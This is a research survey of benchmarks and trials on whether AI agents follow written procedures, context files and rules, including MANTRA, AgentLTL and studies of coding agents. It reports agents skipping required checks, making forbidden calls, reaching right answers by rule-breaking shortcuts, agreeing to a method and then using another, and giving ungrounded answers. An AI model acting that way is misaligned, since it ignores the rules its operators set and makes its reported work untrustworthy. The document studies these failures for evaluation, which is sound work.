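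In the 2025 version, agents that called tools directly completed 27% of the tasks on average, and agents that wrote out their reasoning before each call (a design known as ReAct) completed 48%. When agents had many more tools than a task needed, they nearly always chose a wrong one. In the 2026 version, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of the tasks with ReAct, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. The best combination of model and agent design scored from 57% to 100%, depending on the domain.

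These scores measure outcomes. The benchmark compares the agent's final structured answer with the correct one, so a corrupt success passes.

Preparing a procedure for automatic grading can also change it. One draft instructed the agent to calculate a patient's smoking risk using the "preferred methodology". The refined version listed the categories never, former and current. The researchers later added distracting details and redundant tools to make the procedures more realistic, but every task still needed a single correct answer. Real procedures often leave more to interpretation. A registration procedure from a Texas health centre tells staff in two separate steps to verify a patient's insurance but never explains how. Someone has to decide what counts as verification before a program can check whether an agent followed that instruction.

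### Testing the checks with a logic solver

Writing checks by hand is slow, especially for a long manual. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write both the tasks and the checks. In one task, an employee wants a $2,150 laptop delivered to a home office. Under the company's manual, a warehouse worker should fetch any item in stock, and expensive hardware sent to a home needs a signature and an evening delivery. The checks therefore require one call that assigns the worker and another that sets the delivery options with the right price and type of address. They also forbid a purchase order, because the laptop is in stock.

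GPT-5.4 can make mistakes when it writes checks, so MANTRA also has it write a separate formal model of the same part of the manual. This formal model lists what must be true before each tool is called and what changes afterwards. MANTRA then compares the checks with the formal model using Z3, a logic solver that either finds an example satisfying a set of conditions or shows that none exists. Z3 searches for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that passes every check but violates the formal model's rules.

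In another task, a user wanted a monitor that was in stock. The first draft of the checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but did not specify which had to come first. Z3 returned a sequence that passed these checks although the agent assigned the worker first. The formal model allowed the assignment only after an inventory check. A language model reviewed the conflict and added the missing rule, after which the sequence no longer passed.

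MANTRA also searches for checks that are too strict. For each check, it uses Z3 to look for a sequence that the formal model allows but that fails only that check. MANTRA then uses a language model to decide whether to remove the check.

GPT-5.4 generated 703 tasks from six manuals, and 285 remained after validation and human inspection. One manual is a 16,644-word guide to airline cabin safety with 148 tools, and another explains how to play a doctor in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*. Three of the manuals come from tau²-bench.

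The solver can only show that the checks and the formal model agree on sequences of up to 16 calls. If GPT-5.4 misread the manual in the same way for both, they would agree but be wrong. Anand and colleagues found no such case when they inspected the validated tasks.

### What gets lost in translation

The inspection also found other problems. Some checks required exact text, so an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" in an address would fail. Another check required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies, although the manual listed other suitable foods in a section GPT-5.4 had not seen when it wrote the check. People can correct mistakes like these by loosening the check.

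One rule in the cabin safety manual, that the crew should not tell passengers about a bomb threat, had no workable check. The rule depends on what a message means, which can't be determined by comparing tool names and arguments. Agents have a tool for making announcements, but a check that forbids every announcement would be too broad, and one that forbids a particular sentence would miss any other wording.

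### The lookups that agents skip

Anand and colleagues ran six models (Qwen3.6 36B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 8B) five times on each task. None complied reliably. On the telecoms tasks, the models other than Qwen3.6 36B passed between 40% and 57% of attempts. With only 31 tasks, the margins of error are about 16 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank these five models.

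The failed checks are more informative:

| Reason the check failed | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| A rule about order referred to a call that never happened | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted options | 105 | 1% |

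Every model failed most often because it left out a required call, which accounted for 51% to 71% of its failures. Most of the missing calls were lookups. For example, agents bought equipment without checking the inventory or changed orders without looking up the items.

The models also had different secondary weaknesses. GPT-OSS 20B crashed in 7.6% of its attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely crashed, but in 21% of its failures on the cabin safety tasks it replied without calling any tools. Gemma 4 never crashed, but in 66% of its cabin safety attempts it changed something before looking anything up, compared with 35% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

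Qwen3.6 did best overall, and Anand and colleagues credit this to looking things up first. In the airline and retail tasks, it never made a change before its first lookup. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 never made a change before their first lookup in retail either. The number of lookups seems to matter more. Qwen3.6 averaged 4.1 lookups in its successful retail attempts, while the other models averaged between 1.8 and 2.6. In one task, a customer asked to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. Qwen3.6 made six lookups and left the order alone in all five attempts, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B looked up the order and tried to change it every time.

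### Rules about sequences

MANTRA's tasks usually need only a few calls. Longer procedures with loops and branches call for a richer way of writing rules about order. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For example, the rule that every search must eventually be followed by a citation is:

G(search → F cite)

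G means "at every point in the trace" and F means "at this point or later". The rule fails if the trace contains a search with no citation after it. Rules can also refer to the data in a trace, so one rule can require the agent to close every file it opened.

The benchmark has twelve kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, which need between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools have names such as tool_a and do simple arithmetic. In a typical task, the agent gets a list of numbers, uses one tool for the even numbers and another for the odd ones, and passes the results to a tool that adds them up. Elkoussy and Perez chose meaningless tools so that an agent could not succeed using only what it already knew. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and derives the rules from the resulting trace.

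The rules fall into six layers, with different weights:

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight of each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent took the right branch and avoided the wrong one | 2 |
| Arguments from the prompt | It copied values from the task correctly | 1.5 |
| Global order | The whole sequence of calls is in the right order | 4 |
| Pair order | Particular pairs of calls are in the right order | 3 |
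| Call counts | It called each tool the right number of times | 3 |
| Exact arguments | Every argument is right, including values from earlier results | 1 |

The compliance score C is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the agent kept:

C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make all the later arguments wrong. Order and call counts together make up about 73% of the weight.

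### Scoring one trace

In one of the benchmark's easiest tasks, the agent calls tool_a and gets the numbers 8, 2 and 46. It calls tool_b on each of them, which returns 11 every time, and then calls tool_d, which adds the results to give the correct answer, 33. Six rules apply to this run:

| Rule | Layer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls tool_a | Branching | 2 |
| The agent calls tool_d | Branching | 2 |
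| tool_b comes before tool_d | Global order | 4 |
| tool_a comes before tool_d | Pair order | 3 |
| The agent makes at least three calls to process the numbers | Call counts | 3 |
| At least three of the calls are to tool_b | Call counts | 3 |

The weights add up to 17, and the agent kept every rule, so it scores 1.

Suppose the agent had added the three 11s itself instead of calling tool_d. Its answer would still be 33, but it would break the rule that requires tool_d and both rules about order, which fail when either call is missing. The broken rules weigh 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, so the score would be 1 − 9/17, or about 0.47. The run would be a corrupt success, and most of the penalty would come from the order rules even though the agent's only mistake was to leave out a call.

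These rules can also pass a faulty run, because they compare only the first call to each tool. If the agent had called tool_d after only one call to tool_b, and then made the other two tool_b calls, it would have added up an incomplete list but still scored 1. The benchmark's full set of layers is stricter, since it includes rules for the whole sequence and for the exact arguments.

### Results by layer

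Elkoussy and Perez ran each of seven open models 360 times. The table gives the percentage of rules that each model followed in each layer.

| Model | Branching | Arguments from prompt | Global order | Pair order | Call counts | Exact arguments | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.2 | 99.2 | 68.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 0.874 | 43.3% |
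| Kimi-K2.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 45.0 | 60.3 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 0.831 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 99.0 | 29.2 | 48.9 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6 | 98.1 | 15.3 | 31.2 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.9 | 93.9 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 87.2 | 83.0 | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2 | 74.1 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 86.4 | 68.1 | 0.596 | 55.6% |

Every model does worst on global order and second worst on pair order. The models get global order right between 11% and 69% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only one that also has serious trouble with branching and arguments.

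Models with higher compliance scores do not always give more correct answers. Qwen3-Next-80B has the second-highest compliance score, but fewer than half of its answers are correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 94% of its answers right while following only 15% of the global order rules.

That last result suggests many of the order violations are harmless. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got 96% of the exact arguments right, and many of those depend on earlier results, so it must usually have had those results before it needed them. Elkoussy and Perez point out that models often make several calls at once when the procedure tells them to go one by one. The rules count this as a violation even if the calls don't depend on each other. In a real procedure, making calls together might be a sensible way to save time when looking up three orders, but not when the second call is a payment that the first was supposed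 to authorise.

### Blocking calls that break a rule

The program can also use the same rules to stop an agent during a run. Before each tool call, it checks whether the call would break a rule in a way that no later step could fix. This works for rules that forbid a call. But the program can check rules like the citation rule above only once the run is over, because until then the agent could still add the citation.

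Elkoussy and Perez tried two versions. With block-and-warn, the program blocks the call and tells the agent why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. With soft-block, the program ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. These are the results for block-and-warn:

| Model | Compliance: no blocking | Compliance: block-and-warn | Correct answers: no blocking | Correct answers: block-and-warn |
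|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% |

With blocking, compliance rose for five of the seven models and fell slightly for the two that had scored highest without it. All seven improved on global order. Agents usually accepted the warnings and insisted on a blocked call in at most about 4% of cases. These models can therefore follow the required order better than they do without blocking.

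Five of the seven models gave fewer correct answers with block-and-warn. Elkoussy and Perez report an average gain of about two percentage points, but the average is positive only because Gemma-4-31B gained 40 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 23. Their conclusion that block-and-warn helps most models on both measures therefore does not hold for correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 points, perhaps because the program kept interrupting a way of working that had usually produced the right answer.

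Soft-block was even worse for most models. It ends the run, which leaves the agent no chance to recover, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of correct answers fell to 32.5%. But Qwen3.5-397B got its best compliance score, 0.937, with soft-block.

This is some of the clearest evidence so far that each model needs its own support. The same safeguard reduced a weakness that all the models shared, but it made some models far more useful and others less useful. A developer who had tested it only on Gemma-4-31B would have had no reason to expect it to make other models less useful.

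### Training on the score

Training the model can also improve compliance. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 300 short tasks. Half of the reward for each attempt came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correct answer, and a quarter from closeness to the reference trace.

On the full benchmark, the model's share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, and its compliance score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. It averaged 9 tool calls instead of 50 because it no longer cycled through the tools without making progress.

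The model also improved on procedures it had not trained on. For two patterns left out of training, correct answers rose from 8% to 46% and compliance from 0.63 to 0.80. With unfamiliar tool names, correct answers rose from 23% to 62%. The number of calls hardly changed in either test, so shorter runs don't explain the improvement. The model seems to have learned something general about following steps in order.

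The model still scored zero on the hardest pattern, which combines nested loops with branching, and on a simpler nested loop it fell from six correct answers out of seven to one. The trial can't show how much the compliance score contributed, because the reward included two other measures. It is also unclear whether larger models would benefit as much.

### Checking whether answers come from the tools

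The checks so far cover what agents do, but Elkoussy and Perez also wrote a rule for what agents report. Under this rule, an answer is grounded if every file path, function and other identifier in it appears in a file that the agent opened. This is similar to the data faithfulness check in the transcript audits.

Three models were asked where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. Half of the runs used an ordinary prompt, and the other half used a strict one that told the agent to answer only from files it had read and otherwise to say it didn't know.

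| Model | Prompt | Correct and grounded | Correct, not grounded | Wrong but grounded | Wrong, not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Ordinary | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 4.1% | 3.8% | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 0.3% | 59.4% | 3.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Ordinary | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |
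| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.7% | 42.2% |

The two larger models were right about half the time, but their correct answers almost never passed the rule. The small model often passed it but was usually wrong, sometimes because it had opened the wrong file and then named that file. Asking for strict grounding helped little. Under the strict prompt, 92% of the grounded answers from Qwen3.5-397B were refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no identifiers to check.

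Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the larger models were answering from memory. Some probably were, but an answer can also fail for a less serious reason. In one run, Qwen3.5-397B opened several files and gave a long answer with 76 identifiers. Of these, 53 appeared in what it had read, but the whole answer counted as ungrounded because the other 23 did not.

The results by project do not support the memory explanation either. If the models relied on memory, they should do better on popular projects, which appear more often in training data. Elkoussy and Perez describe this pattern in their discussion, but their detailed figures show the reverse. With the ordinary prompt, 52% of answers were correct for the least popular projects and 24% for the most popular. Popular projects tend to be larger and harder to search, so this comparison can't show whether the models relied on memory.

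An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the same verdict as the rule on 78% of the traces, mostly because both rejected nearly everything. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

### Why the models look so alike

The transcript audits found different violation profiles for GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, whereas in the automatic checks the models in each benchmark share a main weakness and differ mostly in degree. That weakness is order in AgentLTL, but wrong order explains only 2% of the failures in MANTRA. The models may be alike because similar training could encourage all of them to skip lookups and run steps together, which both save effort. However, that may not explain why the main weakness differs between the benchmarks.

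Part of this contrast comes from definitions. AgentLTL's order rules also fail when a call is missing, while MANTRA counts those failures separately. Adding them to MANTRA's order failures would raise the share for order to 21%, still far below the share for missing calls. MANTRA also reports shares of all failures rather than failure rates, so the share for order may be low partly because few of its checks concern order.

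The tasks explain more of the difference between the benchmarks. AgentLTL's procedures are long sequences of arithmetic, and an agent that skips a tool usually can't get the answer. It therefore gains little by leaving out a call, but it has many opportunities to batch calls together. MANTRA's tasks ask for a purchase or a change to an order, which the agent can often make without the lookups that the manual requires. Most models seem to take whichever shortcut a benchmark's tasks make easy.

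The weights affect the overall ranking but not the finding about order, because the results for each layer do not depend on them. Qwen3-Next-80B has the second-highest compliance score, but it would fall to fifth if the two order layers were left out and the other four counted equally. A rule about the whole sequence is also likely to fail more often than the others because it is stricter. An agent that gets each call in the right place 98% of the time would complete a sequence of 30 calls without an error only about 55% of the time. Strictness can't explain why pair order is also weak, but batching can.

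The most important reason may be that checking only tool calls would miss false statements about the policy or the data, which made up more than half of the breaches that Cao and colleagues found in the airline corrupt successes. The checks could detect forbidden actions, but the share of breaches in that category was fairly similar across models and differed least of all the categories. The share for false statements about data varied much more.

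No model appears in both AgentLTL and the tau-bench audit, so their results can't be compared directly. The closest match is between two related Kimi models. In the audit, Kimi-K2-Thinking left out more expected actions than the other two models. Kimi-K2.6, a later relative, ranks fourth of seven on call counts in AgentLTL and shows no sign of the same problem.

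## Coding agents and written project rules: commit histories and controlled trials

MANTRA and AgentLTL test agents on tasks that researchers designed. Coding agents also work on real software projects, many of which have written rules for them. Much of this work is public on sites such as GitHub, so researchers can check whether agents follow rules that developers wrote for their own use. These public records show what agents do in practice, but the projects differ in too many ways to tell how much rule-following depends on the model. Measuring that requires trials that change one thing at a time.

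### Context files

A context file is a text file of instructions that a harness loads at the start of every session in a project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, GitHub Copilot reads copilot-instructions.md, and Codex and many other products read AGENTS.md. Unlike a skill, a context file reaches the agent in full whether or not the task calls for it. A typical file explains how to build and test the software and how to name things, and may prohibit actions such as committing credentials.

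Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 public repositories. The median file had 638 words, and the longest had more than 16,000. They matched each commit with the version of the file in force at the time, and turned the instructions into checks in three steps:

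- A small language model extracted 14,902 instructions, of which it judged 6,552 to be explicit, to describe a concrete action and to leave evidence in the changed files. "Run the linter", an instruction to use a program that checks code style, fails the last condition because a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it.
- For each of the 6,552, a second model wrote ten scripts and ten pairs of test commits, with one commit in each pair that obeys the instruction and one that breaks it. The researchers kept a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This gave them scripts for 4,123 instructions.
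- They ran each script on the commits that touched the right type of file. Only 2,053 instructions had any such commits.

Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71%) checked what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example as the rule. For example, a script might accept only the exact file name that a context file uses to illustrate a naming style.

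### All-or-nothing compliance

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in only some. One reason for this split is that at least half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and a quarter had just one. That can't be the whole explanation, because 86% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits were still followed in all of them or none.

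The checks also push results towards the extremes. A faulty script that requires one particular name will fail nearly every commit. The scripts also check whole files, so if an old part of a file breaks a rule, every later commit to that file fails even if the agent's changes were fine. Many scripts pass a commit unless they find a violation, so the violations they miss make agents look better than they are. Voria and colleagues could not determine which kind of error has the larger effect.

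Compliance also varied with the kind of rule. It averaged 63.6% for rules about implementation details, such as naming conventions, and 49.2% for rules about testing. This was the only difference between categories that remained after the researchers excluded rules with few relevant commits. Compliance with rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, averaged 34%, but there were only 50 of these rules.

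Copilot complied with instructions at an average rate of 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Its lead over Claude Code remained in the stricter samples, but its lead over Codex did not. The effect size for Copilot against Claude Code, measured by Cliff's delta, was only 0.12 to 0.15. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen instruction given to Copilot has a higher compliance rate than one given to Claude Code, minus the chance of the reverse. It would be 1 if Copilot's rate were always higher and 0 if neither product had an advantage. Knowing which product wrote a commit therefore helps little in predicting whether it follows a given rule.

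Even this small difference may have nothing to do with the models. The researchers identified the product behind each commit but not the model, and one product can run several. Copilot users, for example, can choose between models from different companies. The products also have different harnesses and worked in different repositories, with different programming languages and rules. Copilot may have had easier rules to follow. An agent may also comply by accident, if a rule requires something it would have done anyway.

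### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, avoided most of these problems by giving every agent the same rule on the same tasks. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the opening line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. No agent is likely to write this by habit, and a program can check for it. They added the rule as the last line of the real context files for 86 coding tasks from 10 repositories, in one of four styles:

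- Prescriptive: add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- Explanatory: the same instruction, followed by a reason (an audit system uses the comment to identify functions that agents have touched).
- Conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- Prohibitive: never add or modify a function without the comment.

All four sentences require exactly the same thing. Each agent attempted each task three times with each sentence, and a run passed only if every new or changed function had the comment. These are the pass rates:

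| Harness | Model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code | gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Wording made a significant difference for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. The other three all followed the conditional sentence less often than the prescriptive and explanatory ones. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it must first judge whether the condition applies. Giving a reason made no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's pass rate by 22 points and tripled gpt-oss-120b's.

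The fairest comparison is between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because both ran in the same version of Claude Code. Opus 5 leads by 6 points with the prescriptive sentence and by 53 with the prohibitive one. A developer who tried only one wording could conclude either that the two models follow the rule about equally often or that Sonnet 5 mostly fails to follow it. All four sentences are short and clear, so these results are hard to reconcile with the expectation that clear writing is enough for any capable model.

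The low scores of the two open models are harder to interpret because both ran only in qwen-code. Harnesses differ in how they present a context file to the model, just as they differ in whether agents use a skill. The trial also tested only one sentence for each style, so the prohibitive version may have done badly because of its wording. That weakens any general advice about prohibitions or conditions, but the same sentences still had very different effects on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

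Tsuchida and colleagues cite an earlier test of open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. In that test, four models never complied with rules that required them to refuse to contribute, even when the prompt included the rule's exact text.

### Length, position and conflicting files

Developers also worry that an agent will overlook a rule in a long file, or one that another file contradicts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this with a rule requiring a similar comment, in 1,650 Claude Code sessions where agents wrote or changed about 16,000 functions. In sessions without a context file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so agents that added it in other sessions must have been responding to the rule.

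The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed four features of the context files:

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the main file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
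| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis favours no effect over some effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for the contradicting rule. The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker and does not rule out effects of up to about 6 points. The result for the contradicting rule is surprising because the second file told the agent not to put comments of this kind inside functions.

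McMillan varied each feature separately only for Sonnet 4.6. The only test of Opus 4.6 combined three features: the rule in the middle of the file, a second file and a contradiction. Opus 4.6 added the comment to 57.7% of functions in this test and 54.9% in the plain version, which is not a significant difference either.

In the plain version, Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.6. In the wording trial, Opus 5 did as well as or better than Sonnet 5 with every sentence. The two studies used different programming languages and scoring, but each compared its two models under the same conditions, so a developer can't assume that either the Opus or the Sonnet family follows rules better. Opus 4.7 reached 82%, but its score isn't comparable because it needed a newer version of Claude Code and often asked a question instead of writing any code.

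The project and the task mattered at least as much as the choice between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 67.7% on the first codebase and 56.7% on a second, larger one. Within the first codebase, it added the comment to 84.4% of functions when building a button but to only 45.1% when reorganising a sidebar.

Agents also became less reliable as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average, which compounds to 44% lower odds after ten functions. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, and it varied by task: compliance fell steeply when agents built an analytics page but showed no overall decline when they added a login system. Part of the pattern also reflects what agents write late in a session, because compliance stayed high throughout for page and layout files.

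In two thirds of the sessions with the rule, the agent left the comment out at least once, typically by the fourth function, but still added it to 55% of the functions that followed. An agent that followed a rule this inconsistently in a real project would fail most checks that require every function in a commit to comply, and the commit study would count the rule as one that the agent never follows.

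### Rules that go against a model's habits

No model writes the comment unprompted, but for ordinary rules, researchers have to find out what models do when the rule is absent. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) ran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld, and labelled a rule as matching or opposing the models' usual behaviour if at least five of them agreed. The other rules kept their labels from earlier annotation.

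The researchers then tested 12 models three times on 60 coding tasks, each with several user requests and 25 to 35 rules. Across the tasks, they judged compliance with 256 different rules.

| Model | All rules | Rules against usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
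| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the rules that oppose usual behaviour. Because the size of the drop varies, the overall score can exaggerate the gap between two models. Opus 4.7 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points across all rules but by only 0.1 on those that oppose usual behaviour.

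The models mostly do badly on the same rules. Eleven of the 12 did worst on rules about their output. Across individual rules, the correlation between two models' pass rates averages 0.62 and ranges from 0.32 to 0.83. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each model was judged only about 12 times per rule. Huang and colleagues also compared the models' pass rates across broader groups of rules using cosine similarity, where 1 means the rates are in the same proportions. Every pair scored at least 0.987, and they conclude that the models differ in their overall pass rates but hardly at all in their relative strengths and weaknesses. However, cosine similarity is always high when all the pass rates are high. If one model passed 90% on one kind of rule and 70% on another, and a second model did the reverse, they would still score 0.97.

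In about 77% of the failures, the agent omitted something a rule required, mainly because most rules require an action. Agents failed these rules only slightly more often (24%) than rules that forbid or limit something (21%). The same may be true of the missing calls in MANTRA.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, was involved in about 87% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 regraded a small sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared. Changing the judge lowered one model's pass rate by 40 points and raised two others' by 33, so the order of models with similar scores means little. The drop on rules that go against usual behaviour is more reliable, because all 12 models also show it in the verdicts that programs made without an LLM judge.

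### When instructions in different places conflict

Most rules in these tasks stayed in one place, such as the system prompt or the context file, and different places had different rules. The main results therefore can't show whether an agent would follow a rule better if it were moved. Huang and colleagues tested this separately with nine older models and four pairs of contradictory style rules. They put the two rules of each pair in different places, recorded which one the agent followed, then swapped them and tested again.

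Over 916 runs, the system prompt, the context file and the user's request tied for the strongest position, each with a mean rank of 2.2 on a scale from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). Tool descriptions came next at 3.8, and skill descriptions were last at 4.6. Six of the nine models showed this order when analysed separately.

When a skill contradicts a project's context file, agents may therefore follow the context file. But a skill description is a reasonable place for a rule that nothing contradicts. In the main tasks, agents followed 79% of the rules in skill descriptions, the same share as in context files.

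### Agreeing to a method and using another

Agents also break rules that they have explicitly agreed to follow. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao and colleagues called this an execution consistency failure. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied it in six older models that had 50 files to check. The agents were meant to open each file individually, but they also had a tool that processed many files at once.

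With the default wording, none of the models used the intended method in any of 60 sessions, although they agreed to it in at least 90%. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files". If the agents received no other instruction about the method, using the batch tool broke no rule. The results for other wordings are more useful, especially the one that explicitly forbade reading in batches. The table gives the average compliance in ten sessions per cell:

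| Model | Batch reading forbidden | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |

As in the wording trial, a sentence that worked for one model could fail for another. Forbidding batch reading brought Claude Sonnet 4 to full compliance but had no effect on GPT-4o, which often complied when the prompt mentioned a senior auditor.

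Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, but Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%. The batch tool can't be the only cause of skipped steps, because agents also skipped steps when no batch tool was available. In one task, they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, and did so in only 4% of sessions. In another, they had to record a reason for each decision, and did so in 97% of sessions.

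Shin argues that training rewards what a model writes, regardless of how it got there. Recording reasons makes the text look better, but masking data first does not. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment tested it by varying the reward. Shin also claims to prove that such training makes the gap between promises and actions inevitable. The proof shows only that two models can earn the same reward while behaving differently, not that training must produce the one that cuts corners. The models were able to comply, since a single correction was enough to make them do so in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

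### Following a precedent instead of the rule

An agent can also break a rule because it misjudges a case. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen after the agent has decided an earlier case correctly. They tested 13 open models small enough to run on one graphics processor. Such a model might run on a user's device and approve or refuse requests from a larger model in the cloud.

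In one task, the agent received ten requests to delete old files. The seventh file was under a legal hold, which meant it had to be kept as possible evidence. The third file was ordinary in half of the runs. In the other half, it had been under a legal hold that had since been lifted, so the agent should still delete it.

That one correct deletion made a later violation more common in every model, but to very different degrees. Across this and two similar tasks, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, from 99.5% to 76.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 100% to 98.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. These figures somewhat overstate the usual effect, because Tian and colleagues report each model at the decoding setting that produced the largest effect.

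To find the cause, the researchers edited the agent's history so that it had skipped the third file instead of deleting it. This made the agent more likely to skip the seventh file too. The same edit to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect. When asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the tested models wrote that the restricted file was allowed. The models were therefore copying their own decision about a similar file without checking whether the new file was still under a hold, rather than knowingly breaking a rule.

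The main tasks did not include the rule about holds, so they test judgement more than compliance with a written procedure. But the effect also appeared in a telecoms task with an explicit rule against lifting a line's suspension after the contract end date. All four models in that test broke the rule more often after correctly lifting a similar suspension.

A reminder to check each item's status removed most of the effect in one experiment but not in another. Writing the status next to each item removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. This suggests writing procedures so that the relevant fact appears where the agent makes the decision, if the system can supply it. After Tian and colleagues trained 11 of the models on decisions by Qwen3.8-27B, all 11 avoided violations in nearly 100% of runs.

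Precedents might also help explain why agents in McMillan's sessions became less consistent. An agent that has written one function without the comment may copy that omission in the next, although nobody has tested this.

### How much depends on the model

The size of the compliance gaps in these studies depends on which models, rules and sentences the researchers chose, so the gaps give a rough idea of what matters most but are not shares of a common total.

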